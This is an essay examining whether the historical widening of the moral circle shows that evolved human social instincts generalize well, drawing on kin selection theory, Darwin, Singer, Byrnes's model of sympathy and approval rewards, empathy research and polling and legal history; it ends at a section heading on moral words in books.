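# Moral circle expansion as evidence that human social instincts generalize well

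## Social instincts, the moral circle and the argument that links them

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account, usually giving less weight to those further from the centre. Most people place family and friends at the centre, with neighbours, fellow citizens and foreigners further out. Some also include animals and future generations. Moral circle expansion means that, over time, this set grows or those at its edge receive more weight.

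The growth of the moral circle looks odd from an evolutionary standpoint. Humans inherited their social instincts (dispositions to respond to others, such as sympathy, attachment and the wish for approval) from ancestors who lived in small bands, mostly among relatives and people they had known for years. Those ancestors gained nothing by caring about a famine on another continent or a rabbit in a laboratory, but many people now care about both. Some writers find this encouraging and conclude that care rooted in inherited drives must be robust, because it extends so far beyond the conditions in which it arose. Whether they are right depends on several separate claims that people tend to conflate.

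### What natural selection favours

Biologists call an act altruistic if it benefits another and disadvantages the actor, whatever the motive. Animals often act this way, which is hard to explain. *The Expanding Circle*, by the philosopher Peter Singer (1981), gives the example of blackbirds and thrushes that call out when a hawk flies over. The call helps the rest of the flock escape but makes the caller easier to find. If callers die more often than birds that stay silent and hide, genes for calling should disappear. Charles Darwin had seen the same difficulty in humans. In a passage of *The Descent of Man* (1871) that Singer quotes, he wrote that someone ready to die for his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature".

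In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, the biologist William Hamilton (1963) explained much of how altruism can evolve. Suppose that a gene G inclines its bearer to help others, and that a rival version g does not. G spreads if helping raises its share in the next generation, whether or not helping benefits the helper. A relative is more likely than a random member of the population to carry G, because both may have inherited it from the same ancestor. G can therefore spread even when helping a relative leaves the helper with fewer offspring, provided the relative has enough extra offspring as a result.

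How many are enough depends on the coefficient of relatedness, r, which is roughly the chance that the relative carries a copy of the gene by common descent. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, put it at one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings, one-eighth for first cousins, and zero for anyone whose relationship is negligibly small. The result is now known as Hamilton's rule. In the form that appears in LSE's *The Philosophy of Social Evolution Part 2* (2017), selection favours the genes for a social behaviour if and only if

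rb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the actor, both in units of reproduction. Take an act that costs the helper 1 unit and brings the recipient 3. If the recipient is a full sibling, rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost, and the tendency to help spreads. For a cousin rb is only 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, and the same generosity loses.

| Recipient | r | rb when b = 3 | Does help at cost 1 pay? | Benefit at which it would pay |
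|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes | More than 2 |
| Half-sibling | 0.25 | 0.75 | No | More than 4 |
| First cousin | 0.125 | 0.375 | No | More than 8 |
| Unrelated stranger | 0 | 0 | No | None |

The bottom row, where relatedness is zero, matters most for the moral circle. Any benefit multiplied by zero is still less than the cost, so kin selection cannot favor costly help to strangers, however desperate their need.

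Hamilton's model makes simplifying assumptions, including random mating and slow selection, and a number of later studies have questioned how general the rule is. Gardner, West and Wild defend its generality in *The genetical theory of kin selection*. The dispute matters little here, because the argument about the moral circle needs only the rougher claim that selection favours help to close kin far more readily than help to strangers.

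The rule also doesn't describe how animals think, since no animal computes r. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, wrote only that an individual will *seem* to value its neighbours' fitness according to their relatedness, and suggested cruder ways this could come about, such as greater generosity near home than far from it. One of his examples is an experiment in which Niko Tinbergen placed strange chicks among a herring gull's own. The parents accepted the strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching but drove them away by the end of the first week, so at first the gull is ready to care for whatever chick is in the nest. Hamilton's explanation was that newly hatched chicks hardly move, so a chick in the nest is almost certainly the parent's own, and the ability to tell chicks apart becomes useful only once they begin to wander.

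Kinship does not explain all the help that animals give. Robert Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, modelled how selection could favour help between non-relatives when the recipient is likely to return it. Singer illustrates the logic with a drowning stranger. Suppose that a rescuer runs a 5 percent risk of death, that the swimmer would otherwise run a 50 percent risk, and that their roles will one day be reversed. Each then trades one 50 percent risk for two of 5 percent. But each would do even better by accepting rescue and never returning it, so reciprocity needs animals that can recognise individuals, remember what they did and refuse to help those who refused before. Some birds can do this. In an experiment by Krams and colleagues that Stevens and Duque (2016) describe, pairs of flycatchers could help neighbours who had an owl near their nest. Of 32 pairs, 30 attacked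 the owl beside the neighbours who had helped them earlier, two stayed at home, and none attacked the owl beside neighbours who had not helped. Trivers argued that in humans, friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust, moralistic anger, suspicion, some aspects of guilt and certain forms of hypocrisy are adaptations that regulate such exchanges.

Care within the band is harder to explain, and biologists disagree about it. Darwin thought that sympathy among animals extends only to members of the same community, and that the communities with the most sympathetic members would flourish best and rear the most offspring. Hamilton distrusted this kind of explanation because an advantage to the whole group does not stop selfish members from outbreeding generous ones inside it. He allowed that help to neighbours regardless of kinship could evolve where the risk is very slight and the average neighbour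 is not too distant a relative, conditions that a small band might well meet. Singer gives selection between groups a limited role. He argues that a generous group keeps its advantage only if selfish outsiders cannot join and live off it, so generosity within the group would evolve most easily alongside hostility to outsiders. He cites experiments on rhesus monkeys in which the arrival of a strange monkey in an established group provoked much more aggression than crowding or a cut in the food supply.

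Hatred of strangers seemed to Darwin to be innate in dogs and probably in humans too, and he called it "the complement and converse of the true social instinct". This complicates any optimistic inference from the social instincts, because humans appear to have inherited hostility to outsiders as well as warmth towards their own group.

### The circle before and after Darwin

Human moral codes reflect this history. Singer cites Henry Sidgwick's 1874 summary of the duty of kindness as Victorians understood it. They thought it was strongest towards parents, spouse and children, then towards other kin, benefactors and friends, then neighbours and fellow countrymen, and weakest towards people of other races. The anthropologist Edward Westermarck found much the same order in the societies he surveyed in the 1900s, often with no benevolence to outsiders at all. Nineteenth-century writers knew that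 the order could change, however, and one of them described the change as an expanding circle, an image still used today.

The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky published his *History of European Morals* in 1869. In a passage that Singer later placed at the front of his own book, Lecky wrote that the benevolent affections at one time "embrace merely the family", and that "the circle expanding" soon takes in a social class and later a whole nation. After that come groups of allied nations, the entire human race and, last of all, the way people treat animals. Sceptics about a natural moral sense had pointed out that past ages approved of slavery and gladiatorial games. Lecky replied that morals develop in the same direction in every age, though some ages have got further than others. He thought this development was difficult, since people are born with benevolent affections much weaker than their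 selfish ones, and he saw the work of morals as reversing that.

Two years later Darwin gave a similar account, but started it with evolution. As small tribes unite into larger communities, he wrote, "the simplest reason would tell each individual" to extend his social instincts and sympathies to everyone in the nation, even people he has never met. After that "only an artificial barrier" keeps his sympathies from reaching all nations and races, though Darwin admitted that differences in appearance and habits make this slow. He thought sympathy for animals was one of the latest moral acquisitions, and cited the Roman games as a sign that the ancients knew little of it.

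Darwin attributed the widening to several causes. He credited reason with the step from tribe to nation. Humanity to animals, by contrast, "seems to arise incidentally" from sympathies that grow more tender and spread more widely, which sounds like the instinct extending on its own. Once a few people honour and practise the virtue, instruction and example pass it to the young until it becomes part of public opinion. Darwin thought that natural selection for kindness had played a quite subordinate part in spreading such virtues, or none at all. In a footnote, he doubted whether the social instincts "would, by themselves, have ever led us" to love our enemies. He thought they needed much cultivation by reason, instruction and the love or fear of God for that.

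Later readers have therefore found different theories in Darwin. *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* (2021) divides his account of the moral sense into four stages: social instincts, then memory and conscience, then language and public opinion, and finally reason, which brings about concern for all people and all sentient creatures. *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* instead emphasizes his view that morality began in the affections between parents and children and that reason shaped it only afterwards. Darwin's text supports both readings, and people have disagreed about whether feeling, argument or custom widened the moral circle for about as long as they have thought that it widened.

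In *As Man Advances in Civilisation…*, the historian Gregory Radick (2024) follows the passage from 1871 to the 1950 UNESCO statement on race, where it was the only quotation from a scientist, and on to Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where it heads the closing chapter. He also shows how poorly it fits with the texts that now quote it. Darwin ranked the human races from low to high, so that, in Radick's phrase, every reaching out was also a reaching down. Elsewhere in the same book, Darwin expected the "civilised races" to exterminate the "savage" ones, and by exterminate he generally meant drive to extinction. He could evidently look forward to sympathy for all nations while expecting, with detachment, that some of them would disappear, so statements of wide concern should be treated with caution as evidence of the concern itself.

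Singer took his title from Lecky's circle and made the phrase familiar. He attributes the circle's widening to reason and sympathy working together, though his critics dispute his emphasis on reason. He returned to the image in a short essay about distant poverty, *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1997), where he reports asking his students whether they must save a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if it meant muddying their clothes and missing a class. All of them say yes, and nearly all then agree that it would make no moral difference if the child were in another country, provided they could save it as easily. Singer remarks that, by their answers, most of them have reached at least the second-to-last stage of Lecky's sequence, though he grants that many do not act as they say they should.

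### The argument in four premises

Those who take heart from this history rarely set out their reasoning in full. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. The social instincts evolved for life among kin and within a small band.
2. Concern now reaches strangers, animals and people not yet born.
3. The instincts themselves produced that reach.
4. The wider concern is stable when conditions change.

Therefore drive-based care generalizes well.

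A drive here is an innate source of reward or distress that shapes what a creature learns to want. Drive-based care is concern for others that rests on felt responses such as sympathy. Concern can also rest on an impartial principle, a rule that gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. A disposition generalizes when it produces the same kind of response in cases unlike those in which it formed. A few people, including the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, now apply the argument to artificial intelligence as well.

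Hamilton and Trivers offer theoretical support for the first premise, but theory alone cannot establish it. We would also need evidence that the dispositions are inherited, for instance from studies of other social animals or of children too young to have learned much, and evidence about whom early humans met. If bands often dealt with outsiders and benefited from treating them kindly, then selection shaped kindness to strangers too, and finding it today would not be evidence of generalization.

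The natural evidence for the second premise is historical: laws, customs, surveys and conduct towards the same class of beings at different dates. The conclusion depends heavily on what one counts as expansion, because a society may admit a new group to the circle and give its interests almost no weight. People may also profess a concern that they seldom act on. Singer's students are a mild example. Singer gives a harsher one in his remarks on famine, observing that people in rich countries who give at all might send ten dollars or a hundred, and regularly spend as much or more on holidays, new clothes or presents for their children.

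The argument depends mostly on its third premise. An obvious objection is that the instincts are presumably much the same as they were ten thousand years ago, while the circle, if premise 2 is right, is a good deal larger, and something constant cannot by itself explain a change. A defender can fairly answer that people always had the capacity to respond this way, and that larger communities, travel and pictures of distant suffering merely exposed them to new beings. This answer makes the premise testable. If it is correct, people should feel for strangers and animals once they encounter them, with little need for argument or enforcement, and those with the strongest sympathies should tend to have the widest circles. If the circle instead widens because of arguments or new laws, or widens against most people's feelings, the change is largely due to other causes. Darwin's footnote on loving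 one's enemies describes a case of this second kind.

Testing whether wide moral concern is stable requires a different kind of evidence, from times when that concern became burdensome or frightening. Ideally, a study would follow the same people, or at least the same society, through war, scarcity or a period of unchecked power over others, and examine who was still inside their moral circle afterwards. Good behaviour in comfortable periods is weak evidence of stability, because the concern may have depended on the comfort.

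The second premise, that moral concern has spread far beyond the band, doesn't by itself show that instincts which evolved for the band generalize well, though people often argue as if it did. Suppose a country's legislators protect cattle from cruelty because a few philosophers persuaded them to, and its farmers comply to avoid fines. That society now counts the interests of cattle, so its moral circle has expanded by any ordinary measure, but possibly nobody there feels any more sympathy for cattle than before. No real country is this simple, and sympathy surely plays some part in most reforms. But the example shows that the reach of moral concern and the reach of an instinct are different quantities, and that evidence about the first can leave the second almost entirely open.

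It is also harder to show that social instincts generalize well than to show that they can generalize at all. A few cases of sympathy for strangers are enough to show that they can. To judge how reliably they do, we need to know how often they fail, which means counting the strangers and animals that people ignored or harmed as well as those they took in. Other inherited dispositions can generalize too. If Darwin was right that enmity towards outsiders is also innate, it can extend from a neighbouring band to an entire nation that nobody in the village has ever met.

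## How an instinct evolved for kin can respond to strangers and animals

The herring gulls that accepted strange chicks were using presence in the nest as a stand-in for kinship. Every inherited response to other creatures depends on such stand-ins, and a stand-in can be present without the thing it stands for. In *Modularity and relevance*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (2005) distinguishes between the proper and actual domains of a mental module, by which he means a component of the mind that has its own history and processes only inputs that meet certain conditions. The proper domain is the category of things those conditions serve to pick out, while the actual domain is everything that meets them.

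Suppose people have an inherited fear of snakes. Its proper domain is snakes, but its actual domain probably includes a coiled garden hose and excludes a snake lying still under leaves. The proper domain of the gull's parental care is its own chicks, but the actual domain at first includes any chick in the nest.

Natural selection makes a response more precise only when errors are frequent and harmful enough to affect reproduction. If nearly every infant an ancestral human encountered was a relative or a companion's child, tenderness towards infants in general would have worked about as well as tenderness limited to kin, and the broader response could have persisted. Modern life offers many more triggers for this response, including strangers' babies, pets and photographs. Toy designers and cartoonists also create such triggers on purpose.

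So an instinct that evolved for kin can extend to strangers and animals without changing. How far it extends, and to whom, depends on which conditions trigger it, and the main accounts of human sympathy disagree about those conditions.

### Infant faces and parental care

In 1943 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain bodily features evoke tenderness and a wish to look after the person or animal that has them. He called these features the baby schema: a head large for the body, a high, bulging forehead, big eyes set low in the face, round cheeks, short, thick limbs and clumsy movements. To illustrate it, he drew the heads of a child, a jerboa, a Pekinese dog and a robin, which have the rounded look, beside those of a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole, which lack it. Because the response requires only the shape, an unrelated animal such as a robin can benefit from it.

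The baby schema explains the appeal of puppies and seal pups, but it does little to explain sympathy for a grown man in a famine. The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson offers a broader account, in which sympathy descends from parental care as a whole. Human infants stay helpless for years and at first cannot explain what is wrong, so a fixed reaction to crying would serve them badly. A parent does better with an emotion that makes the child's welfare matter and leaves the parent to work out how to help. Batson calls this emotion empathic concern and thinks it arises when someone perceives that another is in need and also values that other's welfare. Kinship and infant features can strengthen either condition, but neither condition requires them. People can therefore feel empathic concern for an injured adult, a lame dog, or a stranger they have only read about in a letter.

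This agrees with the reading of Darwin on which morality began in the affections between parents and children. But some mammals care only for their own young. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb within hours of giving birth and butts away other lambs that try to suckle. Sympathy derived from parental care will therefore be wide only in a species whose parents respond to need fairly generally, as human parents seem to. Batson's second condition also leaves open how far sympathy will extend, because people can perceive a need in someone whose welfare they do not value.

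### Brain responses to other people's pain

Brain imaging suggests one way another's suffering could come to feel bad. Two regions, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, consistently become more active when people watch someone else in pain, and according to the review *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* they also respond to a person's own pain. Perhaps seeing someone in pain triggers some of the same brain processes as being in pain. Such a mechanism wouldn't need to be limited to kin, and the people shown in these experiments are generally strangers. But both regions respond to many kinds of striking event, so the overlap doesn't show that the observer feels anything like the victim's pain.

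The response also varies with who is suffering. The review describes an experiment in which Chinese and Caucasian participants watched clips of Chinese and Caucasian faces being pricked with a needle or touched with a cotton swab. Activity rose in both regions when participants saw the needle prick a face from their own group, but it did not rise in the cingulate when the face was from the other group.

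Such a difference might come from race itself or from any division into "us" and "them". To test which, *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain* put participants into arbitrary teams of mixed race. The teams created some loyalty, with participants rating their similarity to their own team at 3.05 on average and to the other team at 2.50. But team membership made no significant difference to the brain's response to pain, while the race of the face did. Familiarity may partly explain this. The PsyPost news report *Brain imaging study suggests that interactions with other cultures can reverse racial ingroup biases* describes students who had moved to China. Those who had been there for two to four weeks responded more strongly to pain in White faces than in Asian ones, while those who had been there for six to 36 weeks showed the opposite bias. The students were not randomly assigned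 to short or long stays, so the two groups may have differed from the start. If the result is sound, a few months of ordinary contact can reverse the bias.

*Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences in costly helping* (Hein, Silani and colleagues, 2010) connects these brain responses with behaviour in football fans. Each participant watched a man in pain who supported either the participant's favourite team or a rival team, and could then choose to help him by enduring physical pain themselves. When the man supported their own team, the best predictors of helping were activity in the anterior insula and the concern that participants reported. When he supported the rival team, the best predictors of refusing to help were activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and a low opinion of the man. A later paper, *The influence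 of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy*, adds that the insula was more active for a fellow supporter's pain. A rival's pain instead raised activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens and which researchers associate with pleasure and with schadenfreude, enjoyment of another's misfortune.

Activity in a reward region doesn't prove that the fans enjoyed what they saw, since that region has other functions. The predictions are also correlations. The comparison is still useful for understanding the moral circle because kinship cannot explain the difference. Both victims were visibly in pain, and neither was related to the participant. The instinct can respond to strangers, but evidently not to all of them, and loyalty to a football club can determine which. Football clubs are recent in human history, so the experiment may show partisanship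 generalizing at least as clearly as it shows sympathy doing so.

### How innate detectors could train a learned concern

If another person's pain triggers part of one's own pain response, it's not obvious why the effect persists. Someone who winces at a friend's cut finger finds their own finger unharmed, and if the brain learned from each such occasion, the wincing should soon stop. Calling kindness a childhood habit that outlives its usefulness doesn't explain this, because most childhood habits end once circumstances change. People who were not allowed to drive as children, for example, start driving without hesitation when they are old enough.

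This argument comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who taught himself neuroscience largely to work out how social instincts operate. He thinks that lasting concern needs an innate drive behind it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) proposes a model that divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, learns from experience. The other, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives that the genes can specify fairly directly. But everything a person knows about their friends is in the learning system, in patterns of activity that differ from one brain to the next. The genes cannot specify in advance which pattern will come to mean that a friend named Zoe is unhappy, so the model has to explain how an innate drive can respond to her unhappiness.

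Byrnes's answer has four steps.

1. The brainstem has crude detectors for other people. They respond to faces, human voices, a human gait and touch, and any of them can switch on an internal signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning another member of one's species.
2. Other circuits learn to predict that signal from whatever the cortex is representing when it comes on. In time the mere thought of Zoe switches it on, even if she is in another country.
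3. While the signal is on, the brain briefly stops attending to the state of its own body. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is one that it associates with Zoe, so the innate system can treat it as a reading of how she feels. The circuits that make the reading learn only while a person attends to their own feelings, so they never get the lesson that other people's pain is harmless.
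4. The innate system turns the reading into a reward or a punishment.

The second step extends the circle the most. Byrnes compares it to the fear of spiders. A person who sees a large spider and then shuts their eyes still feels distress, because believing that a spider is nearby is enough to cause it. Likewise, believing that a distant friend is suffering can be painful in itself. Because the thought produces a real punishment each time, the person gets no chance to learn that absent sufferers don't matter.

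The size and direction of the reward in the fourth step depend on two further things. Byrnes doesn't write an equation, but his circuit amounts roughly to

reward = s × a × p

where p is how well or badly the other person seems to feel, a is the observer's jolt of arousal, which tracks how much seems to be at stake in dealing with that person, and s is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Give a friend's misery the value p = −1, with a = 1 and s = 1, and the observer receives −1, a punishment. If the sufferer is an enemy, s becomes −1 and the same misery gives a reward of +1. If the sufferer is a friend who seems unimportant, with a at 0.1, the punishment shrinks to −0.1. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show why one mechanism could produce compassion in one case and spite in another, much as the football fans' responses differed with the victim's team. Something similar may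 operate in other species. Byrnes cites an experiment by Bartal and colleagues in which rats released other rats from restraints, but only when they were on friendly terms with them.

Byrnes uses the term "Sympathy Reward" for the pleasure and displeasure that people take in their friends' feelings. Its reach depends largely on how people acquire friends. He suggests that we come to see anyone we associate with good experiences, for whatever reason, as more of a friend, whether or not they are related to us. For example, they may have fed us when we were hungry.

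Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025) derives a second reward, Approval Reward, from the same circuit. People are especially sensitive to someone's feelings when that person looks at or speaks to them, and the person is usually thinking about them then. The circuit therefore teaches people to want others to feel good about them in particular. Approval counts for more when it comes from someone who seems important. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of a four-year-old who idolised him.

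Approval Reward makes people adopt the standards of those they admire. In one of Byrnes's examples, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. This works even when nobody is watching, because imagining an admirer's reaction gives a little of the reward. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may think about how they look to others some 10,000 times a day, and he says the small pleasure they get from it is pride.

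Through Approval Reward, people can come to care about creatures that set off none of the detectors. Byrnes describes people who regard bees as little automatons but start caring about them after reading an essay about bees, or after people they look up to start caring. He adds that the reverse can also happen. The wish for approval works the same way in both directions, and the result depends on whose approval people want. Someone who claims that instincts widened the circle could therefore count Approval Reward among those instincts, but would have to admit that it doesn't favour wide circles over narrow ones.

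Byrnes calls the innate detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid in my mind", but regards his particular account of compassion as much more speculative. People sometimes pity a wounded enemy, which seems to contradict the model's rule that an enemy's suffering is pleasing. Byrnes explains this by saying they briefly switch to seeing the enemy as a friend, perhaps within a second or two. That may well happen, but if people can switch so quickly, the model is compatible with almost any observation. He acknowledges the danger of inventing explanations after the fact, and he doubts that psychological experiments could settle the question. For now, the model is best taken as showing that genes could produce concern for distant strangers using only crude cues and ordinary learning.

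### Suffering that goes unnoticed

Byrnes describes errors of sympathy as false negatives and false positives, terms borrowed from medical testing. A false negative is a failure to respond to a being that merits concern, such as the indifference of many slaveholders to the people they enslaved. A false positive is concern for something that doesn't merit it, such as a teddy bear. Applying these terms requires a view about which beings merit concern, and Byrnes doesn't try to settle that question.

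He lists several ways a false negative can arise. The observer may not be thinking about the sufferer, or may notice them without responding to them as a person, for instance by looking at a deformity and never at the face. The response reverses if the observer sees the sufferer as an enemy, and it weakens if they seem unimportant. The observer may also believe that the sufferer is doing fine.

All of these can be innocent mistakes, but Byrnes thinks people also have a motive for making them. Sympathy Reward makes another's suffering unpleasant, and a person can stop the unpleasantness either by helping the sufferer or by ceasing to notice the suffering. Ceasing to notice is often easier. A person can look away, or find reasons to believe that the victims brought it on themselves, aren't quite like us or don't really mind. If Byrnes is right, sympathy itself gives people a motive to shrink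 the moral circle whenever helping would be difficult.

A comment below *Social drives 2* compares suffering to rubbish in a park. Someone bothered by a single piece of litter might pick it up, but would probably move to another part of the park if a dumpster's worth were spread over the grass. A stronger dislike of litter would not necessarily make them clean it up, because it also makes leaving more attractive. Similarly, the people with the strongest sympathetic feelings may not have the widest moral circles, since some of them may have learned to protect themselves.

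Byrnes is surprised that people ever keep their attention on suffering they could ignore. He suggests that they do so partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate, partly because anxiety involuntarily draws their attention back, and partly out of love and a general interest in other people. People have much weaker incentives to see suffering where there is none, although he thinks anxiety sometimes leads them to do this too. Someone who can't stop worrying that insects are suffering on a vast scale may come to believe that they are, because the belief makes sense of the worry.

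If concern depends on detectors for faces and voices, one photographed victim should move people more than a table of casualties. For years the standard evidence for this was the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to help a particular victim more than victims described only in general terms. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested the weakest version, in which participants learned nothing personal about the victim. In a laboratory game, participants were more willing to compensate those who lost money if the losers had already been determined than if they were about to be. In a field study, people gave more towards a family that a charity had already selected than towards one it was going to select.

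In *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) compared contributions to a single victim with contributions to a group of eight. They identified the victims in some cases, mainly by adding a picture, and not in others. Identifying the single victim raised contributions considerably, but identifying every member of the group had essentially no effect.

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), some people read an appeal about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read an appeal with figures about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. People who were told that donors tend to give more to an identified child gave less to the child and no more to the millions, so total giving fell. One explanation in the paper, which doesn't depend on seeing a face, is that people respond more to proportions than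 to absolute numbers. Ten deaths seem worse in a tiny community than in a large country, and a single victim is effectively 100% of their group.

The effect has not held up well since. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry, part of a public catalogue of replications, records Maier and colleagues' (2024) repetition of the 2007 study as a failure. The entry gives an effect size (partial eta squared) of .000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from .000 to .003. This means that identification accounted for at most about 0.3 percent of the variation in giving, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Other researchers repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online and also found no support for an advantage of the single identified victim.

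These failures remove much of the evidence that people's feelings about one face reliably change what they give, though faces may still affect feelings. The identifiable victim effect is therefore not an established limit on sympathy. But the null result doesn't suggest that human concern grows with need either. If people give the same to one hungry girl as to several million hungry people, the number of sufferers has very little influence on what they give.

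### Error, by-product and generalization

Calling every response outside the proper domain a misfire obscures differences that matter to the argument. A response may rest on a false belief, which makes it an error the person would want to correct. It may be a by-product, which selection never favoured but which accompanies something selection did favour. It may also be a case of generalization. These descriptions can overlap, because the first is about belief, the second about evolutionary history and the third about what the disposition does now.

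If parental care evolved for the benefit of genetic offspring, an adopted child is outside its proper domain. Under Hamilton's rule, the parents' sacrifice is a pure loss because their relatedness to the child is zero. Yet the parents know the child isn't related to them, and they are not mistaken about what it needs. Their care is a clear case of generalization, even though it is an evolutionary by-product. It is also an easy case, because almost everything except the genes matches the setting in which parental care evolved. An adopted baby has a baby's face, lives in the house and depends on the same adults for years.

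A puppy has less in common with the kin this instinct evolved for, but it can be hungry, frightened or in pain, so a person who comforts one is responding to something real. The response is also partly triggered by the infant-like features Lorenz described, and a teddy bear with those features can trigger it too, even though it can't be hungry or frightened. Whether caring about a teddy bear is an error depends on what its owner believes. An adult who keeps a childhood bear on a shelf and would be sorry to see it burn has no false beliefs about it. If the same adult spent money to relieve the bear's loneliness, that would be an error and the money would be wasted, because the bear can't be lonely.

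Wasps are the opposite case. People don't find their faces expressive, their movements look mechanical and they sting, which is enough to put them on the enemy side of Byrnes's circuit. Scientists and philosophers disagree about whether insects can suffer. If wasps can, ordinary sympathy misses them almost completely, and people would not notice the omission from the feeling alone. The bear and the wasp suggest that sympathy follows resemblance to humans, especially infants, more closely than the capacity to suffer. Sympathy looks impressively general in cases where a creature both resembles humans and can suffer.

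When someone sees a photograph of a famine victim, their face detectors respond to ink or pixels, which is as much a mistake as fearing a garden hose because it looks like a snake. But the viewer may well be right to believe that a particular child is starving, and then the mistaken response directs concern towards a real person who needs help. Sympathy for distant strangers probably depends on many useful mistakes of this sort.

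A statistic about a million people gives the detectors nothing to respond to. A reader may picture one of the million and feel for that person, but nobody can feel a million times as much. A reader who still decides that a million deaths are far worse than one is relying mostly on arithmetic and a principle about equal interests. Byrnes would reply that such principles appeal to us largely because of Sympathy Reward. Even if he is right, the feeling only makes the principle attractive, and the reader still needs the principle to judge the size of the disaster.

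### Cues and the beings behind them

A sceptic can take the teddy bear example further. If a certain arrangement of eyes and cheeks is enough to produce tenderness, then perhaps what people call concern for animals is only a liking for that arrangement. The sceptic can cite dog breeding as evidence. Buyers like flat-faced breeds such as the pug partly because they look like babies, and breeders have exaggerated the look so much that many of the dogs struggle to breathe. People who cared above all about the dogs' welfare would be unlikely to buy them.

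But if the objection rests only on where the response begins, it also applies to parents. Their love for a newborn starts from cues too, yet nobody concludes that they care about the cues rather than the child. A better test is whether people keep caring about an animal's welfare once the cues are gone. Many owners go on nursing a dog when it is old, bald and incontinent, and they grieve over it in ways that the baby schema can't explain. The same person may have bought the pug and later nursed an old dog. Byrnes's model allows for this, because its detectors only start the process. They train a response to the learned idea of a particular individual, and that response can continue after the original cue has gone. Cues probably affect whom people begin to care about much more than what the caring eventually consists of.

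One can also reply that the response is a misfire but that this doesn't discredit it, because what natural selection favored doesn't determine what anyone should value. An adoptive mother who reads Hamilton learns something about the origin of her feelings for her child, but that gives her no reason to want to lose them. She can decide that she wants to have these feelings and act on them even on days when they are absent, and caring for her child is then one of her values, whatever its origin.

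Approval Reward suggests how this could happen. According to Byrnes, people identify with the desires that look good to them when they think about themselves from outside, and what looks good depends heavily on what their friends and heroes admire. He imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. Among friends who admire the outdoors, this person will see the walks as an expression of who they are and the reading as a weakness, while among bookish friends it will be the other way round. People use willpower to act on the desires they identify with and try to get rid of the others.

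A pang at the sight of a pig in a lorry could also go either way. A woman whose friends admire kindness to animals may treat the pang as a matter of conscience. She may then read about farms she has never seen, stop eating pork and extend the same consideration to hens, which never gave her a pang. Her concern reaches well beyond the cue that started it, and she can use it to override her response to that cue, for example by refusing to buy a pug, however appealing she finds it. This is about the best case for saying that a misfire can become concern for the being itself.

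If the same woman had lived among pig farmers, she might have seen the pang as squeamishness and trained herself out of it. Byrnes notes that some people take pride in their compassion and others in their viciousness, and the same mechanism turns a feeling into part of someone's character in both cases. He also thinks that learned desires fade unless something keeps rewarding them. On his account, then, a person is likely to keep a concern that began as a misfire as long as the people whose opinions she values, real or imagined, would think less of her for dropping it.

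## Whether the moral circle has in fact expanded

One person's moral concern can widen or narrow with the company they keep, but whether whole societies now give moral weight to more beings than they once did is a question for historians, and the answer depends on what they measure. They can measure a society's stated attitudes (what its members tell pollsters and one another), its language (how its members write and speak about other beings unprompted), the legal standing of those beings (the claims courts will enforce on their behalf), or their treatment (what actually happens to them).

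These four often diverge. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the example of Thomas Jefferson, who saw that slavery was on its way out and kept slaves anyway. Jefferson's attitudes were better than his conduct. Gwern also observes that Americans condemned waterboarding as torture until their own government found it useful, and then stopped counting it as torture. In that case, treatment got worse and the language changed to accommodate it.

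The answer also depends on whether expansion means including more beings or giving more weight to those already included. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, calls these changes in the circle's width and depth. Singer's ideal is a cylinder, in which comparable interests weigh the same whoever has them. Most people's concern is more like a cone, which may be just as wide but gives strangers and animals less weight. As Ruiz notes, women rarely lacked moral standing altogether, so much of what they gained was depth. People have even given some beings negative weight, treating it as good in itself to destroy enemy soldiers or a plague of insects.

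### Polls and statutes

Surveys give the most direct evidence about attitudes, and some record very large changes. In 1958, only 4 percent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. In 2021, 94 percent did. Some of that rise may reflect a growing reluctance to admit disapproval to pollsters, but probably not most of it. A greater limitation is that polling is less than a century old, so there are no surveys of what 18th-century villagers thought of foreigners. People today also disagree about how to treat strangers. *Vindicating universalism* (Blunden and Lane, 2024) cites a recent international survey by Cappelen and colleagues that found wide variation in support for treating strangers with the same trust and generosity as members of one's own group.

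Laws provide a long, dated record of changes in who is protected. Over the past two centuries, most countries have abolished slavery and given women the vote, and many have made cruelty to animals a crime. This is good evidence that moral concern has extended to more people and animals. It is weaker evidence of how much concern they receive, because a statute can forbid a farmer to beat a cow but still allow him to slaughter it. Legal standing can also expand to things that have no welfare. Companies have it, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, so wider legal standing doesn't necessarily show that people's sympathies have widened.

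### Moral words in two centuries of books

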